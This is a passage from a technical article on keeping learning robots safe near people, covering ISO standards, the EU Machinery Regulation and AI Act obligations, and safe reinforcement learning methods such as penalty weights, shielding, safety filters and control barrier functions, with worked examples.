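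| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots for a particular job. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the update was the standard's first major revision since 2011. It states functional-safety requirements that the old edition only implied, and links them to new classes of robot, with test methods for each. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, which help keep intruders from changing a robot's software but don't prevent an authorised update from making a policy worse.

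The second part covers a robot installation from design and commissioning to disposal. A robot that fine-tunes its policy on site does its job while engineers are still setting up its behaviour, so commissioning and operation overlap. An integrator could treat the first hours of fine-tuning as commissioning and let only trained staff near the arm. If learning resumes a year later, the integrator would need to restore those precautions, because performance may drop again.

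Some robots need more than one standard. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of driving when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so an integrator who puts the tool-passing arm on wheels has to find requirements for the driving elsewhere.

The revised ISO 13482 will cover service robots. ISO says it sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots, with additional material on functional safety. It excludes industrial and medical uses, so a humanoid moved from a factory to a hotel reception would fall under a different standard, even if its policy stayed the same.

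Legged robots that carry boxes in warehouses are the main candidates for ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for robots that could become unstable without power. For these robots, the usual last resort of cutting power to the motors may create a hazard. ISO limits the draft to workplaces that keep the public out, and plans a second part on integrating such robots into particular jobs. Until the first part is finished, manufacturers have no dedicated international standard for these robots.

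ISO's published summaries of these standards do not mention learning or updates to a robot's policy. The detailed clauses may still affect both, since any requirement for a reliable stop also applies while a policy is learning. But the summaries mention no limit on how far performance may fall during fine-tuning, or on how much policies from the same training recipe may differ.

### What the Machinery Regulation demands

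Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, a machine built to a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Those requirements are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute, explains in *The new European Machinery Regulation* that there is no transitional period, so manufacturers must follow the old rules until 19 January and the new ones from the next day.

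The regulation's definition of machinery includes robots, although the text never uses the word "robot". It excludes machines specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, where much of the riskiest early learning takes place. It also excludes many household appliances, which may include some home robots. A company that builds a robot for its own factory counts as the manufacturer and must meet the same requirements as one that sells robots. Exhibitors at trade fairs may show a machine that does not comply if a sign says so, but the law requires adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

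Before selling a robot, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, including those that could arise later as its behaviour evolves in intended ways. According to the recitals of the EU regulation, which give the reasons for it, this assessment should also cover foreseen software updates. A manufacturer cannot examine thousands of policies that do not exist yet, so the practical solution is to assume that any of them could command the worst movement the motors allow, and to show that fixed safety functions would still keep people safe.

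Of the several requirements for the control system, the most important for early training is that the manufacturer must prevent the machine and its operators from changing its settings or rules in any way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The text expressly includes the machine's "learning phase".

This ban covers only changes that could lead to a hazardous situation. Read strictly, it could still rule out a great deal of learning, because the policy is itself a rule, every training update changes it, and nobody knows in advance which update will make the arm lunge. The manufacturer can argue that an update is harmless if a fixed limiter would stop the lunge, but not if safety depends on the policy's own good behaviour. The wording therefore favours robots with safety functions that the learning policy cannot change.

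For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the control system must also meet three specific requirements:

- It must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- It must allow the recording of safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must allow people to correct the machine at all times, so that it stays safe.

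A fixed monitor could keep the tool-passing arm within its movement space by stopping the gripper at the edge of the bench. Keeping the arm to its task is harder. A policy that swings the spanner quickly past the worker's face may never leave the permitted space, and software would need some measure of a normal handover to recognise that the arm was no longer doing its task. The boundary doesn't limit force either, so the arm could crush a hand well inside it. The regulation has separate requirements for contact hazards, which, according to Mahler (2024) in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, also cover psychological stress from working near a machine.

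Mahler also points out that customers often decide what a robot does and where. They may change the task from day to day, or fit a new gripper that needs more room. A manufacturer can strengthen the protection by defining the space more narrowly, but that makes the robot less useful. Mahler expects future standards to settle the details. The law is more concrete for autonomous mobile robots, which must either stay inside a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles. A human supervisor must also be able to stop them remotely.

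All of these duties are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to reach, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. That leaves room for argument about learning systems, where the state of the art changes quickly.

### When does an update make it a new machine?

The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", and whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software change qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protection. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

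Suppose a factory retrains the tool-passing arm to hand over screwdrivers, which the manufacturer never intended. The sharp tip requires a new light curtain, and the engineers have to rewire the safety controls to add it. The factory has made a substantial modification and must assess the arm again. If the manufacturer had planned for screwdrivers and sent out the new policy itself, the update would not be a substantial modification, however much the arm's behaviour changed. The original risk assessment should already have covered it.

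An unplanned update that makes the arm clumsier without requiring new guards falls between these cases. It increases the risk but does not meet the definition. The definition also offers little protection if nobody examines the update, because the factory will treat the change as substantial only after someone notices that the arm needs a new guard.

The regulation makes updates easier to trace. A robot has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. It must also log each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years after the upload. An investigator could use these records to establish which version was running when an arm hit someone, but not whether anyone had tested that version near a person.

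### Does a frozen network have self-evolving behaviour?

The Machinery Regulation's strictest procedure requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, to examine safety components and safety systems built into machines if they use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A policy that only hands over tools does not need this examination if separate equipment protects the worker. If the manufacturer relies on the policy itself to slow the robot near people, the policy performs a safety function and could need the examination.

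The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On the narrow reading, the term covers only systems that can keep learning after sale. The recitals exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving", which supports this reading because a network with frozen weights no longer learns. The recital on risk assessment also describes evolution as happening during a product's life.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading, under which a network that was trained and then frozen also counts. It says the risk comes from behaviour that emerged through learning, whenever the learning took place. It also notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen, so the narrow reading would leave most of them out. Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain business from the broad reading, but the recitals also give that reading some support. They justify outside assessment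 partly on the grounds that these systems are opaque and depend on data, which remains true after a network is frozen. They also exclude software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", an odd description of a trained network.

The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", while the broad one better fits the stated reasons for the rule. Neither works well for some systems now in use. A manufacturer might keep a hand detector's weights frozen for a month at a time, then replace them with retrained ones, so the detector changes repeatedly after sale without changing itself. A policy like the one in *VLRLA* changes its own behaviour while its weights stay frozen.

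The dispute may matter less in the short term than it appears to. A second list of products in the regulation includes devices that detect people. Manufacturers may certify these devices themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body has to be involved. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns in April 2026 that existing standards covered the new AI requirements only partly. If so, a frozen hand detector sold as a separate device would probably need outside assessment on either reading. Once a suitable standard exists, the narrow reading would let its manufacturer avoid that assessment.

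Four manufacturers' associations asked to postpone outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after official guidance on the term "self-evolving" is complete, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that such systems are high-risk for good reason. In an updated paper published in March 2026, the industry dropped the request without explanation and asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

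That guidance is still unfinished. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) reported in November that the subgroup working on AI safety functions had 41 members and planned to have draft texts ready by 12 January 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group approved four other chapters on 5 November 2026, including ones on vibration and seat restraints, but the editors had not fully agreed on the AI text. Even a finished guide would not be binding. The European Commission told the expert group that binding interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice, so the question may remain open until someone brings a case.

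### How the AI Act's postponed duties affect robots

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for AI with certain listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

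The December 2027 date applies to a list of uses that have little to do with how a robot moves. Evaluating workers is one of them, so the date could affect a warehouse robot whose software also rates workers' performance. The duties would apply to the rating software, whether it ran on a robot or an office computer.

The August 2028 date matters more, but the Omnibus also changed how it applies to machinery, by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

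The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight and robustness. Manufacturers will also have to report serious incidents and monitor products after sale, and monitoring is especially relevant to a system that keeps learning. Until the new requirements apply, a notified body can assess a learned safety component only against the Machinery Regulation's existing text. This period could last about 18 months.

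A policy that only performs the task may fall outside the new requirements. Under the Omnibus, a safety component includes any component whose failure would endanger people, even if its main purpose is convenience or automation. A policy that could make an arm lunge at a worker seems to fit that description. But classing a product's AI as high-risk also depends on whether the product's own safety law requires outside assessment, and the Machinery Regulation requires it for learning systems only when they perform safety functions. The tool-passing arm's policy could therefore keep learning beside a worker without being classed as high-risk, as long as the manufacturer relies on fixed equipment to prevent injury.

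## Can a robot learn a safety limit without breaking it first?

A robot can learn a task without breaking a safety limit only if its designers already know something about what is dangerous. Otherwise, the robot has to cross the limit to find it. Safe learning methods differ mainly in how much prior knowledge they need and how strong a safety guarantee they provide in return.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish three levels of safety. The weakest is a soft constraint, such as a penalty for hitting the worker's hand. The robot can still try any action, so it may be unsafe during training, especially at the start, though it usually becomes safer. A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of an unsafe action, but a few still occur. A hard guarantee rules out every unsafe action from the first step, for example with a safety filter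 that checks each action against a model. The model must cover everything the robot and its surroundings might do that affects safety.

Most research uses soft constraints, which need no such model. Krasowski and colleagues consider them most promising where an unsafe action does no major damage.

### Learning from a penalty

The usual mathematical form of a soft constraint is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action earns a reward, as before, and also incurs a cost. For the tool-passing arm, the cost could be 1 whenever it hits the worker's hand above the force limit, and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for the policy π that

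maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Many algorithms turn this into an ordinary learning problem by subtracting the excess cost, multiplied by a penalty weight λ:

maximise J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

After each round of training, the program adjusts the weight by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under.

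Suppose the arm can choose between two handovers. The fast one is worth 1.0 but hits the hand too hard 20% of the time. The slow one is worth 0.9 and hits too hard 2% of the time. The limit is 5%, the weight λ starts at 0, and η is 1. The slow handover is better once λ exceeds 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56.

| Batch of 100 handovers | Handover chosen | Hard contacts | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
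| 1 | Fast | 20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Fast | 20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Fast | 20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Fast | 20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Slow | 2 | 0.57 |
| 6 | Slow | 2 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Fast | 20 | 0.69 |
| 8 to 12 | Slow | 2 per batch | 0.54 |

The arm hits the hand too hard 80 times before it first slows down. It then repeats a cycle of one fast batch and five slow ones. This averages exactly 5 hard contacts per 100 handovers, so the arm now meets the limit, but a worker at the bench during a fast batch still takes 20.

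A real policy changes more gradually, but it still violates the limit first. A weight that starts at zero and stays positive equals η times the total excess so far, so it cannot reach 0.56 until enough excess has built up. The collision penalty in Tetteh and Fleming's driving runs also rose slowly.

A larger step size would shorten this phase. Starting with a high penalty weight would skip it in the example, because the arm already has correct estimates of how risky each handover is. An untrained policy has no such estimates, and even with a heavy penalty, the robot has to hit people's hands to learn them.

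A robot may also never learn to stay within the limit for a whole attempt. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tested a penalty-weight method on a simulated road with a speed limit. At the end of training, the method's measured probability of completing an attempt safely was zero.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

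Suppose the tool-passing arm has never tried a shortcut behind the toolbox. In one workshop the space there is empty, and in another the worker rests a hand in it, hidden from the cameras. The arm has recorded the same data in both workshops, so without other information it must treat them alike. Trying the shortcut would hit the hand in the second workshop, while never trying it would miss a useful route in the first. More data about other routes cannot show whether the shortcut is safe unless the designers know of some connection between those routes and the shortcut.

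If a learner may never violate a constraint, it cannot learn unless it starts with some actions that are safe under every version of the constraint that might be true. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) states this formally.

Designers can supply this knowledge in different ways. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) sorts safe-exploration methods by what they assume. Some assume the safety constraint is fully known. Others assume a safe fallback, and they generally also need to know how far inside the limit the fallback stays to reach zero violations. The paper's own method assumes that the learner can always safely abstain. A robot arm would probably abstain by stopping, but stopping would not free a hand it had already trapped.

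### Growing a safe set from a safe start

In safe exploration, the robot starts with actions its designers know are safe and adds others as it collects data. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm keeps a list of every version of the constraint that still fits the data and chooses only actions that are safe under all of them. Each result may rule out some versions and so allow more actions.

For example, an arm could learn how fast it may touch a hand by practising on a dummy with a force sensor. In the spring model of a collision, the peak force is proportional to the speed. Suppose the limit is 280 newtons, and the designers know only that the peak force is between 100 and 400 newtons for each metre per second. Before any trial, the arm can safely move at up to 280/400 = 0.70 metres per second.

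The arm touches the dummy at 0.70 metres per second, and the sensor, which is accurate to within 10 newtons, reads 140. The force per metre per second is therefore at most 150/0.70, or 214 newtons, so speeds up to about 1.3 metres per second are now known to be safe. In a second trial at 1.3, the sensor reads 260 newtons, which raises the known safe speed to about 1.35. The true limit is 1.40, which the arm has approached without exceeding.

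The result depends on the assumed starting range. If the dummy's hand were pinned to the bench, the spring model would give about 645 newtons for each metre per second, far outside that range. In the first "safe" trial, the robot would then press with about 450 newtons, over three times the limit for sustained contact.

Even a correct range may not be enough. Sridharan and Yoo prove that when trying safe actions reveals too little about the other actions, no learner can both stay safe and approach the best possible performance. They also show that much of the difficulty disappears if the constraint only has to hold on average, which is all a penalty weight is meant to achieve.

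A similar result applies to whole policies. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2021) shows that a learner can avoid violations with a probability as close to 1 as desired if it starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. If such a policy exists but is unknown, the paper guarantees only that the total violation stays bounded. That bound may be reassuring when a violation means an overheated motor, but it is much less so when a violation could crush someone's finger.

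### Testing the claims of zero violations

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) is the most direct challenge to the need for prior knowledge, but it reduces the knowledge needed and doesn't show that a robot can do without any. It presents a way to assure safety with a handful of samples, without an initial policy that keeps the system stable. It also investigates the fundamental limits on what a learner can ensure when information is scarce.

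Other methods come close to zero violations but do not reach it. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), a simulated learner began with a cautious estimate of the safe region and expanded it over 20 episodes. It still failed four times, the last time in episode 15. The final policy's cost was on average 2% above the lowest possible.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a second critic to estimate the probability of failure, and restricts the policy to actions for which that estimate is low enough. The paper proves a bound on the probability of failure throughout training. Some failures still happened, mainly because the safety critic was a neural network that was inaccurate early in training.

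These results fit the pattern that Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, found in earlier work. Methods that make no additional assumptions typically satisfy safety constraints only after training converges, or have some failures during training.

### Checking a policy against many possible robots

Three methods from 2026 have explicit assumptions, which makes them easier to judge. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge. They assume that the initial model's error has a known bound, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, for every robot within that bound.

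Their method models the robot with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error bar, which shrinks as data arrive. The program draws M complete versions of the robot from this model. Before each attempt, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every version f_1 to f_M,

where Δ is a safety margin. The policy must also visit situations that the model is still unsure about, so that the robot keeps learning. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends.

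A policy that passes in every sampled version also keeps the real robot's expected cost within the limit, as long as at least one version is close to the real robot. The proof shows that this holds in every episode with high probability, but the guarantee may require a huge number of versions. Suppose a random version has a 10% chance of being close enough in each state variable. With three variables, about 3,000 versions give a 95% chance that at least one is close in all of them. With six, it takes about 3 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover so few.

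In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart, the method stayed within its safety limit in every training round across five runs. A version that checked only the model's average prediction broke the limit in both tasks.

They then tried the approach on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around a pile of tyres. They first trained the model on recorded drives and replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its safety limit.

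The limit applied to the expected total kinetic energy lost in collisions. Such a limit would not suit a robot near people. With a limit of 0.1 joules per attempt, a robot could deliver a 2-joule blow in one attempt out of 20 and still comply. That is nearly four times the energy the contact limits allow for a free hand. Vignola and colleagues leave limits that hold in every state to future work.

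The guarantee of good performance also applies only to policies that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose the arm starts by passing tools to the left of the worker's head, and passing them to the right would be quicker. If every gradual shift between the two routes includes paths that hit the head, the method will never find the quicker route.

### Keeping a way back

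Goodall and Belardinelli check individual actions instead of whole policies. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region the robot never leaves while the backup is in control. At each step, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the robot took the policy's proposed action once and then followed the backup for N steps. If the whole predicted path, including its error margins, stays safe and ends in the invariant set, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup takes over.

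*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a related idea, switching to a cautious earlier policy when the learned model becomes too uncertain.

If each check allows a probability ε_t of a violation, the chance of a violation over a whole attempt is at most the sum of these values. A simulated hopping task had 1,000 steps and ε_t = 0.0001, so the guaranteed chance of completing an attempt without a violation was only 90%.

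A robot arm that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in eight hours. To keep the total chance of a violation below 1%, the chance for each decision can be only about 3.5 in 100 million. On a bell curve, that is about 5.4 standard deviations from the mean. The proof assumes that the bell curve describes the real uncertainty well, which is hard to verify that far from the mean because such events almost never appear in the data.

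Goodall and Belardinelli's method had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten simulated tasks at the end of training. But they report temporary violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had accurate error margins. Their guarantee applies only after that point, so it doesn't cover the period when a nearby person would need it most.

The learned policy was also still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, so an engineer could not remove the shield then. In the hopping task, the backup overrode the policy at every step. The robot stayed up and earned the full 1,000 points for doing so, but apparently made no forward progress.

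The method can handle moving obstacles if their motion is known. Goodall and Belardinelli describe unknown motion as an open challenge, and the motion of a worker's hand is not known in advance.

### Blending in a safe controller

When a backup controller takes over completely, the robot's action no longer depends on the learned policy, so the policy gets little information about how to improve. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, therefore combine the two gradually:

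action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × safe action.

The weight w is 0 well inside the safe region and 1 at its boundary. The system learns a sharpness setting that controls how quickly w rises in between. Halfway to the boundary, w is 0.38 when the sharpness is 1, its lowest value, and 0.08 when the sharpness is 5. The blend also reduces exploration noise near the boundary, because it multiplies the learned action's random part by 1 − w.

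The AutoSafe system had no violations in four simulated tasks. The counts below are averages over five runs and seem to cover all of training.

| Method | Pole on a cart | Blood glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic alone | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Penalty weight | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Sudden switch to the safe controller | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
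| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty-weight method had more violations than plain soft actor-critic in three of the four tasks, so adding a safety term to the objective can make training more dangerous. The sudden switch used the same safe controller as AutoSafe but still averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor. This suggests that the controller could not always recover when it took over late, and that AutoSafe avoided violations partly by intervening earlier.

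AutoSafe also learned safely on a real cart-pole across three runs, making 50 decisions a second. As the policy improved, it relied less on the safe controller.

These methods all require a safe controller that engineers have designed from an approximate model of the robot. With blending, if the learned policy steers left around a hand and the safe controller steers right, the average of their commands may send the arm straight into the hand. AutoSafe instead switches completely to the safe controller at the boundary, so the designers must place that boundary far enough from the hand for the arm to recover.

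### Torque limits tied to demonstrated safety

An earlier approach accepts that the robot will make mistakes and keeps it weak while it makes them. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, limited the torque, or turning force, of a robot's motors and raised the limit only as its behaviour became safer. They assumed that the robot can do damage only in states the designers have marked as unsafe, and that the worst damage is proportional to the torque limit. After each round of practice, they set

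torque limit = D_safe / p′,

where D_safe is the acceptable expected damage and p′ is a cautious prediction of how often the robot will be in an unsafe state in the next round. With D_safe at 0.5, a predicted rate of 40% allows 1.25 newton metres, and a rate of 20% allows 2.5. If an update makes the policy worse, the limit comes down again.

The prediction starts with the unsafe rate just measured and adds two allowances, one for the stronger torques that a higher limit would permit and one for the policy update itself. The algorithm restricts how much the policy can change in one update. At the setting used, up to about 13% of the policy's actions could change, and the second allowance covers the case where all of these are unsafe. In simulation, removing either allowance caused expected damage to exceed the limit.

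The torque limit also never rose by more than 5% per round. In simulation it started at 0.1 newton metres and could rise to 3, which takes at least 70 rounds. At five 10-second attempts per round, that is almost an hour of practice before the robot can use its full torque.

A real PR2, a two-armed research robot, had to swirl a cup full of almonds without spilling them. In five tests of just over eight minutes each, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 with no torque limit.

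The experiment on the physical robot, a PR2, had a weaker safeguard than the method prescribes. The starting torque limit should be below D_safe, so that expected damage stays acceptable even if the robot is always in an unsafe state. Held and colleagues set D_safe at 1.3 newton metres but had to start at 1.8 because the PR2's joints had so much friction. Expected damage in the first round would therefore stay within the limit only if the robot was in an unsafe state less than 72% of the time. This condition held in all three runs that measured expected damage, but nobody could have guaranteed that before the robot moved.

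## How can a safety filter guarantee safety whatever the policy proposes?

A safety filter can keep a robot safe under any policy, even an untrained one, by making sure the robot always has a safe action left. If the robot could still stay safe after the action the policy proposes, the filter passes that action to the motors. Otherwise, it sends a safe action instead. Like every hard guarantee, this one depends on the accuracy of the model behind it, in this case the filter's.

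### What the filter checks

Krasowski and colleagues set out the parts that all such filters share. The designers first decide which states are safe, meaning that they satisfy every safety requirement. The filter then applies a check φ to each state s and proposed action a. The result φ(s, a) is 1 only if every state that the action could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action of its own. The verified actions in state s are

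A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}.

The check may reject an action that would have been safe, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The filter must look more than one step ahead. Suppose the tool-passing arm's gripper is moving at 0.8 metres per second towards a still hand and must stop before a boundary 20 centimetres away. The policy chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the arm at 5 metres per second squared. If the policy proposes to keep the same speed, the gripper will move 8 centimetres before the next action. That leaves 12 centimetres, and the gripper needs only 6.4 to stop, so the filter accepts the proposal.

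If the policy proposes to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, the gripper would move 10.5 centimetres and reach 1.3 metres per second. It would then be 9.5 centimetres short of the boundary but need 17 centimetres to stop, so the filter rejects the action.

Real movements are never this exact, so the filter computes the reachable set, which contains every position the robot could occupy given the possible errors and disturbances. The entire set has to pass the check.

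### The proof

We can prove by induction that at every step the robot is in a safe state and has at least one verified action.

1. The engineers start the robot in a state where the claim is true, for example standing still and well away from anyone.
2. Suppose the claim is true at some step. The filter sends either the policy's action, if it is verified, or another verified action, and the claim says there is one. By the definition of the check, every state this action could lead to is safe and has a verified action. The claim is therefore true at the next step as well.

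The robot therefore stays safe at every step. The proof doesn't depend on how good the policy is, because the policy only proposes actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states the result for any sequence of policies a learning algorithm might produce, so it covers a bad random seed, a drop in performance during fine-tuning and an update that makes the policy propose a lunge.

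If the model is accurate, early training is no more dangerous than late training. The filter might reject nine out of ten proposals from an untrained policy and one in a thousand from a trained one, but the robot stays in safe states either way. If the model is wrong, early training can be riskier, because an erratic policy takes the robot to the edge of the safe region more often. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the robot will be useful, since an arm that always brakes would satisfy it.

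### Finding the safe region

For a small problem, a computer can find the safe region by working backwards from the accidents. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a delivery drone that moves between the squares of a grid while the wind pushes it off course. The computer first marks the squares with buildings as unsafe. It then marks every square where, whichever way the drone flies, the wind could push it into a marked square. It repeats this step until no more squares qualify. From any unmarked square, the drone can always avoid a crash, whatever the wind does.

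This takes time proportional to the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a leading method for continuous motion, becomes infeasible above about four state variables. A seven-joint arm has 14, counting only the joints' positions and speeds.

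### Replacement, projection and masking

Filters differ in what they do about an action that fails the check. Action replacement substitutes a verified action ψ(s) that need not resemble the original:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

The substitute can be a fail-safe action, such as braking, or a random choice from the verified actions. Action projection finds the verified action â closest to the proposal:

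executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

Action masking prevents the policy from choosing an unverified action in the first place. If there is a fixed list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each unverified one to zero and scales up the rest:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / (sum of π over the verified actions).

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues map the policy's whole range of actions onto the range the filter has verified. For example, if the arm can move its gripper sideways at −1 to 1 metres per second and the filter has verified speeds from −0.4 to 0.4, the mapping shrinks the first range to fit the second.

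| Filter | Policy proposes 0.3 m/s | Policy proposes 0.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a stop | 0.3 | 0 |
| Replacement at random | 0.3 | Anything from −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Projection | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Masking | 0.12 | 0.36 |

All four are equally safe, but they affect learning differently. Under projection, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 produce the same movement and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one that was nearly safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Projection also concentrates much of the robot's exploration at the edge of the verified range. Random replacement spreads exploration evenly over the verified actions. With fail-safe replacement, an untrained robot mostly gets experience of stopping.

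Masking keeps the policy's pattern of exploration, but the filter has to compute the whole verified range at every step. The squeezing method also requires the verified range to have the same centre as the full range. If a hand rests to the right of the gripper and speeds from −1 to 0.4 are safe, the arm can still use only −0.4 to 0.4.

When the filter intervenes, the learning program can also credit the reward to either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot took. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the robot took. When Krasowski and colleagues tested this, it improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. The best results came from recording the action the policy proposed and subtracting a penalty whenever the filter intervened. Unlike the penalties for hitting a hand, this penalty lets the robot learn which actions are dangerous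 without anyone getting hurt.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a robot may use up its remaining safety margin. The designers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. At the edge h is zero, so the condition says that h may not fall any further, and the robot cannot cross.

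Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.3 metres from a person. If d is the distance between them, the margin is h = d − 0.3. Let α be 2 per second. While the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed u, the margin shrinks at rate u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(d − 0.3).

The robot may approach at up to 1.4 metres per second when it is 1 metre away and up to 0.4 metres per second when it is half a metre away. It must stop at 0.3 metres. If it always moves as fast as the rule allows, its margin beyond that stopping distance follows h(0)e^(−2t). Starting from 1 metre away, the margin falls from 70 centimetres to 26 after half a second and 9 after one second, and it never reaches zero.

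The filter usually works by projection, which limits the robot's speed towards the person without changing its movement in other directions. If the robot is half a metre from the person and the policy proposes moving towards them at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.6, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.4 and keeps the sideways speed at 0.6.

The calculation assumes that the robot changes speed instantly and that the filter acts continuously. The first assumption is reasonable here because a robot that follows the limit from 1 metre away has to slow down at 2.8 metres per second squared, which the brakes in the earlier example can do.

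The second matters more. If the filter acts only every 0.6 seconds, a robot that sets off from 1 metre away at 1.4 metres per second travels 84 centimetres before the next check, which is more than its 70-centimetre margin. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove that the continuous rule carries over to a robot with separate time steps if the steps are short enough. Over a step of length Δt, the margin keeps at least a fraction 1 − αΔt of its value, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. They suggest steps of 0.01 seconds or less, so the robot in this example would use up at most 2% of its margin per step.

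Now let the person walk towards the robot at speed w. The margin shrinks at rate u + w, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(d − 0.3) − w.

| Distance | Person standing still | Person walking forward at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Approach at up to 2.4 m/s | Approach at up to 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | Approach at up to 1.4 m/s | Retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 m | Approach at up to 0.4 m/s | Retreat at 1.2 m/s or faster |
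| 0.3 m | Stop | Retreat at 1.6 m/s or faster |

Once the person is closer than 1.1 metres, the robot has to back away. If it can retreat at only 1 metre per second, it cannot meet the condition below 0.6 metres, and the person closes the last 30 centimetres of margin in half a second. In that case h was never a valid control barrier function for this robot, because the definition requires a permitted action in every safe state. An arm bolted to a bench has the same problem once it runs out of room to pull back.

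Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable h is hard to find, especially when obstacles move. Designers often settle for a weaker requirement that permits a collision if someone else made it unavoidable. For an arm near people, this can mean that the arm must have stopped by the time anyone touches it. Experiments with people in the workspace have mostly tested filters of that kind.

### Moving along the safe surface

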